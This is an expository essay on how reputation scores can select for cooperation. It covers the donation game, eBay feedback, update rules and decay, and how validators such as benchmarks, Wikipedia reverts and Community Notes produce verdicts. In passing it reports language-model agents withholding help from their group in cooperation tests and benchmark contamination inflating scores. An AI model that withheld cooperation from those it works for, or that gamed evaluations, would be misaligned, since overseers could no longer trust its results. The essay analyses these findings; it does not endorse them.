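# Reputation earned by validated contribution and lost through poor judgment, as a selector for cooperative behaviour

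## Why a record of past conduct could favour cooperation

A reputation system records how each participant behaved in the past, condenses the record into a score, and shows the score to others deciding whether to deal with that participant. The auction site eBay introduced one in February 1996, letting users rate one another as positive, neutral or negative. Gossip served a similar purpose in villages and trades long before that, and biologists and economists have studied how it affects behaviour. In *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) define reputation broadly as shared information about an individual's qualities, including cooperativeness.

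Some systems tie an agent's reputation score to checked results. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, contributes a piece of work or judges someone else's work or a question of fact. Somebody then validates the result by deciding whether the contribution was good or the judgment sound. The score rises after a good result and falls after a bad one. Designers hope that over many interactions this will make cooperation more rewarding than exploitation.

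### The problem in a single meeting

In the donation game, one agent can give up an amount c to give another a larger benefit b. Helping counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. Suppose c = 1 and b = 5, and two agents each have one chance to help the other. If both help, each ends up with 4; if neither does, each has 0; and if only one helps, the helper ends up with −1 and the other with 5. An agent therefore does better by refusing, whether its partner helps (5 against 4) or refuses (0 against −1). The difference is 1 in both cases because an agent that refuses keeps the c it would have given up.

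The same arithmetic applies in a large population whose members meet at random, which Nowak and Sigmund (2007) consider in *How Populations Cohere*. If a fraction x of the members help, a helper earns 5x − 1 on average and a refuser earns 5x. When nine in ten help, a helper earns 3.5 and a refuser earns 4.5. If strategies that earn more spread, either because successful agents leave more offspring or because others imitate them, helping declines until nobody helps and everybody earns 0. Each member would earn 4 if everybody helped.

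Theorists keep using the donation game because it is so simple. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), which surveys the games in this literature, credits it with isolating the question of how an observer should revise a donor's reputation after seeing one action. But every agent in the game is able to help, so the game cannot represent an agent that would like to help but lacks the skill.

### Partners who meet again, and strangers who do not

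Repeated meetings can make helping the better choice. This is direct reciprocity, in which one agent helps another because the other can later return the help or withhold it. Suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another with the same partner, so a pair can expect two rounds in all, and that the partner helps until the first refusal and never again. An agent that always helps this partner expects 4 in each of two rounds, or 8 in total. An agent that always refuses gets 5 in the first round and nothing after that. With these payoffs, helping yields more than refusing once the chance of another round exceeds one in five.

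Strangers have no such hold on each other. A buyer who finds a scratch on a second-hand record can't credibly threaten to withhold future custom if they were never going to deal with that seller again. Nowak and Sigmund observe that in much of economic life, one-off dealings between anonymous partners are replacing long associations among neighbours and relatives, which is why economists care about the problem.

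A shared record can support cooperation even between agents who never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who are known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund describe a simple model in which no two agents meet twice. Each agent's score starts at 0, rises when the agent helps and falls when it refuses. Some agents, called discriminators, help a recipient unless they know its reputation to be bad. Refusing still saves an agent 1 today, but it lowers the score that the next stranger will consult. Cooperation can evolve in this model if agents know each other's scores often enough, given the cost and benefit of helping.

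People seem to use such records. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski put Swiss students into eight groups of ten and gave them pseudonyms. A donor could give up 2 francs so that a receiver gained 4. The students knew that the receiver would never be able to repay them, and each donor could see what the receiver had done in earlier turns as donor. According to Takács and colleagues, participants helped more readily when the other person had a record of helping.

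### The loop

Put the pieces in order and they form a loop. Take a platform for translators.

1. **Act.** A translator delivers a text, or a reviewer gives a verdict on one.
2. **Validation.** A client or a second reviewer decides whether the translation was accurate or the verdict sound.
3. **Update.** The platform raises or lowers the score, giving some weight to the latest outcome and the rest to the old score.
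4. **Treatment.** Clients, or the platform's own rule for allocating jobs, use the score to decide who gets work, at what price, and whose verdicts count.
5. **Payoff.** The translator earns more or less as a result.
6. **Response.** The translator keeps its way of working, changes it or leaves, and others may copy what they see succeeding.

Then the translator takes the next job and the loop starts again. Quite different things can happen at steps 4 to 6, and people call all of them "selection", so it can be misleading to treat the loop as a single mechanism that produces cooperation.

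### Sorting, discipline and evolutionary selection

Sorting directs work or influence to agents that are already better, without changing how any of them behaves. For example, five of ten translators might always be careful and the other five always careless. If clients choose at random, half the jobs go wrong. If clients use the score to send nine jobs in ten to the careful five, one job in ten goes wrong.

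Something like this happened in the laboratory experiment reported in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*. When participants could choose their partners, the more productive paired up and shared their high output, which left the less productive to pair with each other. Contributions, measured as a share of what each participant had, also held up better over the rounds than when the experimenters assigned partners. The result for contributions is less certain, because under free choice cooperation rose in the five groups recruited online but fell in the sixteen recruited through a university.

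Discipline improves an agent's conduct now because the agent fears losing future gains. The clearest case comes from a change eBay made in May 2008. Until then, a seller could respond to a negative rating by rating the buyer negatively, and many unhappy buyers kept quiet. eBay then restricted sellers to positive ratings or none. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users through the change. They measured conduct with separate, anonymous star ratings that eBay did not change. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate.

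Klein and colleagues compared the same sellers before and after, so a shift of trade towards better sellers cannot explain the rise. Their interpretation depends on buyers having used the stars in the same way throughout. As evidence of this, they report that the number of ratings and the share of buyers who added stars changed little. The sellers with the worst ratings improved but still ranked below the others, so behaviour on the site improved even though differences between sellers remained.

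The theoretical model in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes that everybody already knows each seller's costs and abilities. There is nothing left to learn about who is good, so a score is useful only for getting sellers to make an effort.

In evolutionary selection, strategies that earn more spread through reproduction, imitation, learning or replacement. Nowak and Sigmund simulated this in computer tournaments in 1989. They began with random strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (the two-sided donation game is a special case of it), added occasional mistakes, and let the higher-scoring strategies multiply. Constant refusal took over at first. Then a small cluster of near-copies of tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, grew and displaced it. Under tit-for-tat, one mistake sets off a long run of alternating refusals,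 so a forgiving version that sometimes helps even after a refusal soon replaced it. Unconditional helpers then drifted in because the ability to retaliate had almost no use among so many helpers, and after that constant refusal could return.

The population changed because some rules multiplied and others died out, without any of those programs fearing for its future or changing its own rule. The tournaments relied on each program's memory of its partner, not a public score, but the last stage of the cycle should still concern anyone who runs a public score. When nearly everyone behaves well, checking records brings little benefit, and agents that no longer check can spread.

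A public score can affect this process through imitation as well as earnings. Takács and colleagues note that reputation may guide whom people learn from, and that cooperation increases further when agents with high standing give less weight to the strategies of those with low standing. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) applies the idea to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by having them play the donation game across many generations.

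If the average job on a platform goes better after a score is introduced, any of these processes could be responsible. Following the same agents over time, as Klein and colleagues did, separates discipline from the rest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. When copies of one model fill every place in a group, a model that responds to the stakes and one that follows a fixed habit can play identically. The paper's remedy is to vary the risk the group faces, include actions that no payoff-seeking agent would take, compare each model with the best reply to fixed partners, and mix different models together. Discipline cannot change an agent that cooperates or cheats out of fixed habit, so a score can then help only by routing work around that agent or hastening its replacement.

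### Competence is a different target

Real work takes skill, which the donation game leaves out. A programmer could contribute excellent code for a year in order to slip in a hidden flaw and sell knowledge of it. Each validated contribution would raise the programmer's score until someone found the flaw. A well-meaning reviewer on the same project who kept missing errors would lose score with each one. The programmer would outrank the reviewer for most of that year, even though every individual validation was correct.

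Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, measured competence and cooperation separately in eight language models, most of them released in 2025. Ten copies of a model played a game of twenty rounds. Each copy had tasks that required pieces of information held by others, and the sender lost nothing by passing a piece on. The experimenters instructed every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. To isolate competence, they had software answer every request, so that a model only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. To isolate cooperation, they had software make all the requests, so that the result depended on the model's replies.

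OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of the best possible output in the competence test but only 15.2% in the cooperation test, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 25.6% and 86.4%. The three models with the highest competence figures had the three lowest cooperation figures, so a score based on the competence test would have ranked the least cooperative models highest.

The test covered only eight models, and one of the results is hard to interpret. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received truthfully, but it reached only 17.2% of the best output when software generated the requests. Yadav and colleagues interpret the low figure as withholding. The model might instead have struggled to handle so many automatic messages, which would be a failure of competence. The test may therefore not separate cooperativeness from competence as cleanly as its design suggests, though the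 contrast between o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Other work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperated less in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) concludes from a set of 38 games that certifying agents on capability tests does not establish whether they cooperate and sustain relationships.

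People appear to judge a partner's ability to help separately from their fairness. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) used wealth as a stand-in for the ability to help. When two partners were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one. When the choice was between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one, they put fairness first, most strongly when wealth was liable to change. A single score that combines both traits would prevent people from making this trade-off themselves, because the score already sets how much of one trait makes up for a lack of the other.

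A competence score can still be useful. A platform that wants accurate translations has good reason to lower the score of a well-meaning translator who makes mistakes, but it shouldn't expect the translators who remain to be especially honest.

### What has to hold

A score can favour cooperation only if it tracks cooperative conduct. Takács and colleagues warn that people can buy a fake reputation without ever making the sacrifices that helping requires. Even an accurate record covers only what somebody observes, and Barclay (2025) argues in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* that this limit can do harm.

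Barclay models an agent whose regular partner may drop out, for instance through injury or bankruptcy. The agent can incur a one-off cost to make the partner more likely to stay. If the partner drops out, the agent finds a replacement with probability f. With the payoffs used above, and help that raises the partner's chance of staying from one half to three quarters, help that nobody sees is worth 2(1 − f) to the helper. If helping costs 1, it is worthwhile when no replacement exists (f = 0), because it is worth 2, but not when f is three quarters, because it is then worth only 0.5. If others see whether the agent helps, and treat a failure to help as defection, helping is worth 6 + 2f, which rises from 6 to 7.5 as f goes from 0 to three quarters.

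When partners are easier to switch, people have more reason to give visible help and less reason to give invisible help. Scores make partners easy to compare, and probably easier to replace, so a reputation system could well have both effects. This result comes from a model with illustrative numbers, but Barclay also cites experiments in which people were less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available.

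The score must also affect payoffs. Klein and colleagues cite a finding by Anderson and Magruder that an extra half star on the review site Yelp led restaurants to sell out 19 percentage points more often. If customers don't look at the score, or the agent already has all the work it wants, even the most careful validation won't change the agent's earnings.

Finally, a good record must be worth more to an agent than it could gain by cheating. Suppose a good record brings an agent 2 extra in each of ten more rounds, so that it is worth at most 20. That is more than enough to deter an agent that would gain 1 by cheating, but not one that would gain 50 from a single dishonest deal. The record is worth less if the agent cares little about later rounds or can come back under a new name, and it is worth nothing if the agent is about to leave. Klein and colleagues point to work by Cabral and Hortaçsu,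 who found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before they quit than over their careers as a whole. These sellers may have stopped making an effort once their score no longer mattered to them, but the bad ratings may also have driven some of them out.

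## How a score rises, falls and fades

The formula that turns outcomes into a score determines how much an agent loses from one dishonest deal. Suppose a translator's first 20 jobs pass validation and the next three fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, common update rules produce scores from 0.30 to 0.87 from the same 23 outcomes.

### Averages and smoothing

The simplest rule is addition, and *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gives eBay as an example. If each good outcome adds a point and each bad one removes a point, the translator ends up with 17. Sums reward volume, because somebody with 200 good jobs and 100 bad ones would score 100.

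A running average divides the good outcomes by all outcomes, which gives 20/23, or 0.87. Written as an update, the rule is

new score = old score + (latest outcome − old score) / n

where the outcome is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and n is the number of outcomes so far. Since n keeps growing, each new outcome has less effect. After 1,000 good jobs, a failure lowers the score by only about 0.001, so a long record makes misconduct cheap. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (2014), which mentions Amazon as a company that averages past feedback, notes that agents can cheat under such rules because old scores weigh so heavily.

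Exponential smoothing keeps the weight of the latest outcome constant:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × latest outcome

The update weight λ is the share of the new score that comes from the latest outcome. With λ = 0.1, a success moves the score a tenth of the way to 1 and a failure moves it a tenth of the way to 0. A translator who starts at 0.5 has 0.55 after one good job and 0.94 after twenty. Three failures in a row then bring the score down to 0.85, 0.76 and 0.68. An outcome loses half its influence on the score after six or seven more jobs.

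Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use smoothing to score agents built on the language model GPT-4. Each completed task receives a grade between 0 and 1 that combines the quality of the work with how late it arrived, and the smoothed score affects which agent gets the next task. (In their formula λ stands for the share that the old score keeps, the reverse of its meaning here.)

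Qi and colleagues write that an agent's reputation converges toward its average performance, but the score keeps fluctuating around that average. With λ = 0.1, the score of an agent that succeeds nine times in ten typically differs from 0.9 by about 0.07. A smaller λ would make the score steadier but slower to reflect a real change in conduct.

An agent can also get stuck with a low smoothed score. If others stop dealing with the agent, no new outcomes arrive that could raise its score. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* addresses this by keeping every score above a small positive minimum.

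### Counting good and bad outcomes

The Beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail estimates the chance that an agent's next outcome will be good. It counts r good outcomes and s bad ones and computes

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Every agent starts with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome, and its score is the share of its outcomes that are good. A newcomer therefore has a score of 0.5, and one success raises it to 0.67, whereas a running average would raise it to 1. Twenty good jobs and three bad ones give 21/25, or 0.84.

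The name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Before any outcomes, the curve is flat. Good outcomes shift it towards 1, bad ones shift it towards 0, and more evidence makes it narrower. The score is the mean of the curve, so it doesn't show how narrow the curve is. An agent with 100 good outcomes and 100 bad ones has a score of 0.5, the same as a newcomer with no record.

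Prost (2026) therefore argues in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that systems should keep a measure of uncertainty next to the score. One such measure is 2/(r + s + 2), the share of the total count that comes from the two imaginary outcomes. It is 1 for the newcomer, 0.08 for the translator and about 0.01 for the agent with 200 outcomes.

The counts don't have to be whole numbers. In Jøsang and Ismail's scheme, a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each count, and a large transaction can add more than a small one. Weighting by size makes it harder for an agent to build a score from trivial sales.

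As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, the plain Beta model assumes that each agent has a fixed chance of success. Three failures at the end of the record therefore count the same as three at the beginning. If the translator has recently stopped checking the work, the score of 0.84 is a bad forecast of the next job.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount old evidence. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. They suggest basing the factor on how quickly the agent's conduct is likely to change. With a factor of 0.9, twenty successes bring r to 8.78 rather than 20. After the three failures, r is 6.40 and s is 2.71, so the score is 7.40/11.11, or 0.67.

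| Rule | After 20 good | After 3 more, all bad | Same 23 outcomes, bad ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Beta, no discounting | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Smoothing from 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Beta, counts multiplied by 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Discounting also caps the Beta score. With a factor of 0.9, r can never pass 10, so even a flawless agent stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and a client who requires a score above 0.95 would hire nobody. With a factor of 0, only the latest outcome counts, and the highest possible score is 0.67.

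The rules also differ in how long a failure stays visible. Under smoothing, the translator needs 16 good jobs to climb from 0.68 back to 0.94. Under the Beta rule without discounting, the score fell only from 0.95 to 0.84, but recovering takes 63 good jobs. An agent that cares mostly about the next few jobs loses more under smoothing. For an agent that also cares about later jobs, the comparison is closer, because the smaller drop under the Beta rule lasts much longer.

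### Unequal steps and the pass mark

Many designers make a score harder to earn than to lose. Prost recommends this and cites social psychology research that found people lose trust more easily than they gain it. On eBay, a seller's first negative rating led to a sharp drop in sales. Prost adds that the asymmetry depends on people's prior attitudes and can disappear under some conditions.

Suppose each success adds a fixed amount g to the score and each failure subtracts a larger amount l, with the score held between 0 and 1. Away from those limits, an agent that succeeds with probability p changes its score by pg − (1 − p)l per round on average. This is positive only if

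p > l / (g + l)

With g = 0.02 and l = 0.2, the score climbs only if the agent succeeds more than 91% of the time. The translator starts at 0.5, reaches 0.9 after twenty good jobs, and drops to 0.3 after the three failures. Its success rate of 87%, though respectable as an average, is below the 91% threshold.

A designer who wants reputation to be "slow to earn and quick to lose" might add 0.02 for each success and subtract 0.2 for each failure. The designer may not notice that these values set a pass mark of 91%, the success rate above which a score tends to rise. Over a long run, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time has a score near 1 in most rounds, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a score near 0. For an agent within a percentage point or two of the pass mark, the average change per round is tiny compared with a single loss of 0.2, so its score wanders over most of the range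 and depends largely on luck.

The pass mark applies to the success rate, which depends on how hard the work is. The score of a careful contract translator who gets 88% right will fall, while that of a careless menu translator who gets 95% right will rise. Agents that understand the rule have a reason to refuse hard jobs. Prost argues that a system should distinguish an honest error from persistent error or bad faith. Fixed steps cannot do that because they depend only on whether each outcome was good.

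Colony, a company whose software lets organisations run on a blockchain (a shared ledger that needs no central operator), described a milder rule in an early version of its protocol. According to Colony's *Reputation*, satisfactory work earned reputation equal to the payment for the task, excellent work earned one and a half times as much, and unsatisfactory work lost the worker reputation equal to the payment. If all tasks pay equally, a worker's gains and losses balance when 50% of jobs are satisfactory and the rest unsatisfactory, or when 40% are excellent and the rest unsatisfactory.

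Unequal steps needn't produce such a sharp division if they shrink as the score approaches its limits. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) models trust between organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. In a simplified version of its rule, each full-strength success moves trust a tenth of the way to 1, and each full-strength violation moves it three tenths of the way to 0. A partner that behaves well 90% of the time then averages 0.75, and one that behaves well 75% of the time averages 0.5. Better conduct earns more trust at every level, but the average score understates how often a partner behaves well.

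Some systems multiply an agent's influence by a fixed factor after each mistake. This method, known as multiplicative weights, never takes influence below zero.

### Penalties, discounting and inactivity loss

Designers use "decay" to mean a penalty after a bad outcome, the discounting of old outcomes, or a loss of score for inactivity. The three mechanisms give agents quite different incentives.

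Colony currently halves every member's reputation every 600,000 blockchain blocks, or about 3.5 months, with the reduction applied gradually, block by block. A member with 1,000 points who stops contributing has 500 after 3.5 months and about 93 after a year, however good the earlier work was. Members earn new reputation when an organisation pays them in its own token. Someone who steadily earns 100 points every 3.5 months settles at about 144.

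Colony's stated reasons for the rule are that it encourages consistent contribution and keeps influence with people who have contributed recently. The halving applies to busy and idle members alike, though, so an idle member loses influence only because others go on earning. If everybody stopped work for a year, each member's share of the votes would stay the same.

Discounting can leave an idle agent's score unchanged. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. Each agent has two Beta counts that start at 1. Both shrink by about 1% per round, so their ratio stays the same. An agent with counts of 21 and 4 still scores 0.84 after 100 idle rounds, but the counts now add up to about 9 instead of 25. The score is therefore less certain and easier to move. One failure would lower it to 0.76, compared with 0.81 before the break.

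Johnson writes that this makes sustained participation necessary for high influence, but the proposed formula for voting weight doesn't support this claim. It combines an agent's score with a measure of how much other agents trust it, and does not use the size of the counts. An idle agent's score therefore contributes as much to its vote as it did before. For idleness to reduce voting weight, the formula would have to include the uncertainty.

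*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate online tools, data sources and one another. Like Jøsang and Ismail's version, Cairn shrinks the evidence over time but leaves the two imaginary starting outcomes intact. As the evidence shrinks, the starting outcomes matter more, so an idle score drifts back to 0.5.

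Cairn halves the weight of its evidence every three days. A tool with 20 good ratings and three bad ones falls from 0.84 to 0.72 after nine days without a new rating, before Cairn adjusts further for thin evidence. A tool with the opposite record rises from 0.16 to 0.28 in the same time. Bad agents can therefore improve their scores by waiting, while good agents need new good ratings to keep theirs. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, an agent that had turned unreliable lost most of its work, gradually came back into use as the evidence against it faded, and then failed and lost its standing again.

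Pant and Yu instead record damage separately from current trust. A full-strength violation raises damage by 60% of the gap between its existing level and the maximum of 1. For a partner with a clean record, the first such violation raises damage to 0.60, and a second in the next period raises it to about 0.82. In each period 3% of the existing damage heals, so half of it is gone after about 23 periods without a violation.

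The damage slows the recovery of trust because the model multiplies every gain in trust by one minus the damage. If trust stands at 0.8 when the violation occurs and neither side depends heavily on the other, trust falls at once to 0.56. If the partner then cooperates fully in every period, trust takes about 15 periods to return to 0.8, compared with about eight without the damage record.

In Pant and Yu's equations, this effect mainly slows the recovery of trust, although they call it a "trust ceiling" and describe it as a lasting limit that prevents a full recovery. As long as damage stays below 1, steady cooperation keeps raising trust towards 1, and recovery is slowed less as the damage heals. Their tests across 78,125 combinations of settings gave a median recovery of 111% after 35 periods of cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit. A designer who wants a permanent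 limit would have to cap trust itself.

The separate record lets the model distinguish between partners that a single score would treat alike. Two partners can both have a score of 0.56, one because it is new and still building trust, the other because it recently broke an agreement. The model lets the new partner's score rise faster.

### Where a newcomer starts

Every rule needs a starting score for an agent with no history, and that choice can affect its score for a long time. Under smoothing with λ = 0.1, a flawless agent reaches 0.9 after 16 jobs if it starts at 0.5, and after 22 if it starts at 0. In a new Colony organisation, nobody has earned any reputation yet, so the founder can hand out an initial set of reputations to reflect trust that already exists in the team.

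A middling starting score also makes an unknown agent look mediocre. Cairn shows an unrated tool as 0.5 with a confidence of zero, and leaves it out of recommendations until it has enough ratings. Johnson's newcomers also start at 0.5, but they have the minimum voting weight and can't review others' work until they have a longer record.

EvoMap, a marketplace where AI agents publish material for other agents to reuse, combines most of these devices in one formula. In the maker's own description, EvoMap's *Reputation System*, every agent starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score is

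reputation = 50 + positive score − negative score

held within the scale. The positive score can reach 50 points. Up to 25 come from the share of an agent's work that passes review, up to 12 from stated confidence in work that others have actually used, and up to 13 from a composite rating of quality. EvoMap then multiplies the sum by the number of items published divided by 30, until the agent reaches 30 items. An agent with two items that both passed review gains less than 2 points from its perfect pass rate.

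The negative score subtracts up to 20 points according to the share of work that reviewers reject and up to 25 according to the share withdrawn after acceptance. Both maximums are halved for agents with five items or fewer. EvoMap penalises withdrawal more because other agents may already have relied on the faulty work. Before quality bonuses, an established agent with no withdrawals or other penalties scores above the newcomer's 50 if more than 44% of its work passes. The bonuses lower that threshold, so the system is lenient compared with one that requires 91%.

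Specific violations add to a separate penalty, from 5 points for a verdict that deviates from the consensus to 30 for a third serious strike. EvoMap multiplies this penalty by 0.97 each day and cancels it once it falls below half a point. EvoMap says a 30-point penalty takes roughly three months to clear, but by this formula about 2 points remain after 90 days and the penalty disappears after 135.

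The penalty shrinks at the same rate whether an agent behaves well or does nothing, although EvoMap presents this as a reward for sustained good behaviour. The pass rate and rejection rate count old and new items equally, so an agent with hundreds of accepted items can let its standards slip for some time before its score changes much.

Starting everyone at 50 helps honest newcomers, but also anyone who can open a second account. EvoMap estimates that an agent with one accepted item out of ten has a score of about 32, so it could gain about 18 points by returning under a new name. Prost argues that a new identity should be worth less than a damaged one, because otherwise harsher losses give agents more reason to abandon their records. Prost describes an older system, Sporas, that starts newcomers at the lowest possible score. Agents gain nothing there by changing identity, but an honest newcomer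 starts level with the worst agent in the system.

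## Who decides that a contribution was good or a judgment poor

The update rules take verdicts of good or bad as given, but validators have to produce those verdicts, and they make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of sound translations and passes 40% of faulty ones. A translator who gets every job right then has a recorded success rate of 90%, and one who gets half of them right has a rate of 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. Under the rule with a pass mark of 91%, even the flawless translator's score would tend to fall.

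A system can base its verdicts on a checkable outcome, clients' opinions, whether the work survives later scrutiny, or agreement with other judges. These measure different things, and agents that care about their scores will adapt to whichever one the system uses.

### Checkable outcomes

Some results can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast of rain comes true. But a test measures only performance on that test, and agents can learn to pass it without getting better at the work it is meant to assess.

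*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how scores can mislead on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare AI models. Public questions leak into training data, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The paper cites audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a test in which GPT-4 filled in masked answers from a widely used exam in 57% of cases, well above chance. Developers can also report only the tasks on which their model did well.

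The choice of questions can distort a test result even when none of the questions leak. Suppose two models each solve half of all tasks, and the tester keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails. The first model then gets full marks and the second gets none. Wohnig and colleagues, who give this example, propose keeping questions secret until the test and replacing some of them every round. Question writers would also publish a hash of the questions and answers in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text but stops matching if anyone alters it. Other validators would later open a random sample and check it. To judge the quality of the questions, Wohnig and colleagues propose peer review and a reputation system for the validators.

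Some checks are also stronger evidence than others. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a marketplace for AI programmers should record the strength of the check with every outcome. It ranks static analysis, which inspects code without running it, below automated tests, and automated tests below review by an expert who tries to break the work. Each agent would also have a separate record for each type of task. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate under automated tests, plus ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. Another has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. For an audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million, the proposed system would rank the second agent higher, although the first would probably have the higher score if all their work were combined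 into one number.

The proposal is conceptual, and Chishti and colleagues report no experiment. Ranking the checks doesn't establish how many automated passes are worth as much as one pass from an expert. A formula for the score would need that number, which they leave unmeasured.

### Client ratings

Most work has no decisive test. Clients can at least say whether they were satisfied, and they notice things a test would miss, such as courtesy and punctuality. But someone who buys a translation usually can't read the original, so a fluent mistranslation may well get five stars.

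Clients also decide whether to rate at all, and some clients may be fake. The fear of retaliation that kept eBay's buyers quiet before 2008 is one reason public ratings make sellers look better than they are. Prost cites an analysis that found eBay's ratings overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and points out that a missing rating is also informative. A system that ignores unrated sales may therefore overestimate buyers' satisfaction.

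Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, guards against the opposite problem, that people will criticise too freely. A user who votes down an answer loses one reputation point. This discourages careless votes, but it also penalises honest criticism, and Prost objects that the site never checks whether a down-vote was justified.

Averages of client ratings also hide disagreement. Prost mentions research that found a significant fraction of users on the review site Epinions were controversial. No single public score for such a user can suit both admirers and critics.

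### Survival under later scrutiny

A system can also judge a contribution by what other people later do with it. In 2007 Adler and de Alfaro built such a system for Wikipedia and described it in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. Editors gained reputation when later editors kept their changes and lost it when someone soon undid them. The program worked this out by comparing successive versions of an article, so users didn't have to rate each other. It gave more weight to later editors who had high reputations.

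Adler and de Alfaro ran the program on the entire Italian and French Wikipedias, about 690,000 pages and 5.6 million revisions. Changes by low-reputation authors were more likely than average to be undone. Human judges were also more likely to find them poor. This second result is more important because the program had not used human ratings to compute the scores.

Later editors produce these verdicts in the course of their own work, with no extra effort. But work can survive because nobody looked at it. An error may stand for years on an obscure page, and a sound paragraph may be removed from a disputed page within an hour. An author's score therefore depends partly on where the author works, and the safest way to protect it is to avoid contentious subjects. Johnson calls this the "safe contribution trap" and proposes a bonus for contributors whose work survives a formal challenge.

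Johnson's own protocol, *Deliberative Curation*, treats silence as approval in ordinary cases. A new item enters the shared store of knowledge if no established agent objects within a set period, for example three hours, or six for sensitive topics. This works only if a competent agent has read the item.

Survival is also a slow test. Prost cites research showing that highly novel scientific papers are more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but that this recognition comes late. Such papers would count as failures if the waiting period were short, but a long one can let a bad contributor keep a good score for years.

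### Agreement with other judges

Judgments need to be validated just as contributions do, and often the only available standard is what other judges said. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), works this way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives less weight to support that this viewpoint would predict, so a note that only one political camp likes gets little credit, even if that camp is large.

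A version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* from 2024 or 2025 sets out how raters gain and lose standing, though X may have changed the details since. A rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings the rater has made and s is the number that matched the note's final status, either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". The term h counts the times the rater called a note helpful when other raters overwhelmingly marked it as harassment or abuse. A rater with 30 valid ratings, 21 of which matched, scores 0.70. A single endorsement of an abusive note would reduce that to 0.37.

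A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and generally before the note first received a status. Otherwise raters could raise their scores by going through old notes and agreeing with the known result.

The algorithm runs in two rounds. After the first, it drops the ratings of anyone who has made fewer than ten ratings or whose score is below 0.66, and the second round decides which notes appear. The second round also ignores a contributor's ratings if the share of their own notes that end up "Not Helpful" is more than a fifth of the share that end up "Helpful".

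Twitter announced in a 2022 post that new contributors would have to rate notes before they could write them. They would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes once it reached five. According to the platform's explanation, quoted in Social Media Today, this number falls when a contributor's rating is the opposite of the status the note later reaches.

Notes that never reach a status have no effect on a rater's score. The Columbia Journalism Review examined almost two million notes and found that the vast majority stayed in the category "Needs More Ratings", where notes go when raters who disagree on an issue can't reach a consensus. A rater's record is therefore weak evidence of how well that person judges divisive cases.

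A few people may also have a large influence on the consensus. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that bad raters making up 5 to 20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

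### Why agreement can reward conformity

*Community Notes by X* points out that the filter removes users who predict the group's decision poorly. A user can predict that decision well and still be a poor judge of notes.

Suppose one translation in five is faulty. Each reviewer notices the fault in 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly sees a fault in 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer who sees a fault should conclude that the translation is faulty with probability 0.6. But a second, honest reviewer will report a fault with a probability of only

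0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4

Suppose two reviewers each earn a point when their verdicts match, and one notices a fault that she thinks the other has a 40% chance of reporting. She expects 0.4 points for reporting it and 0.6 for keeping quiet. If all reviewers reason this way, they pass everything and agree perfectly. The problem is worst when faults are rare or hard to notice, which is also when a platform most needs careful reviewers.

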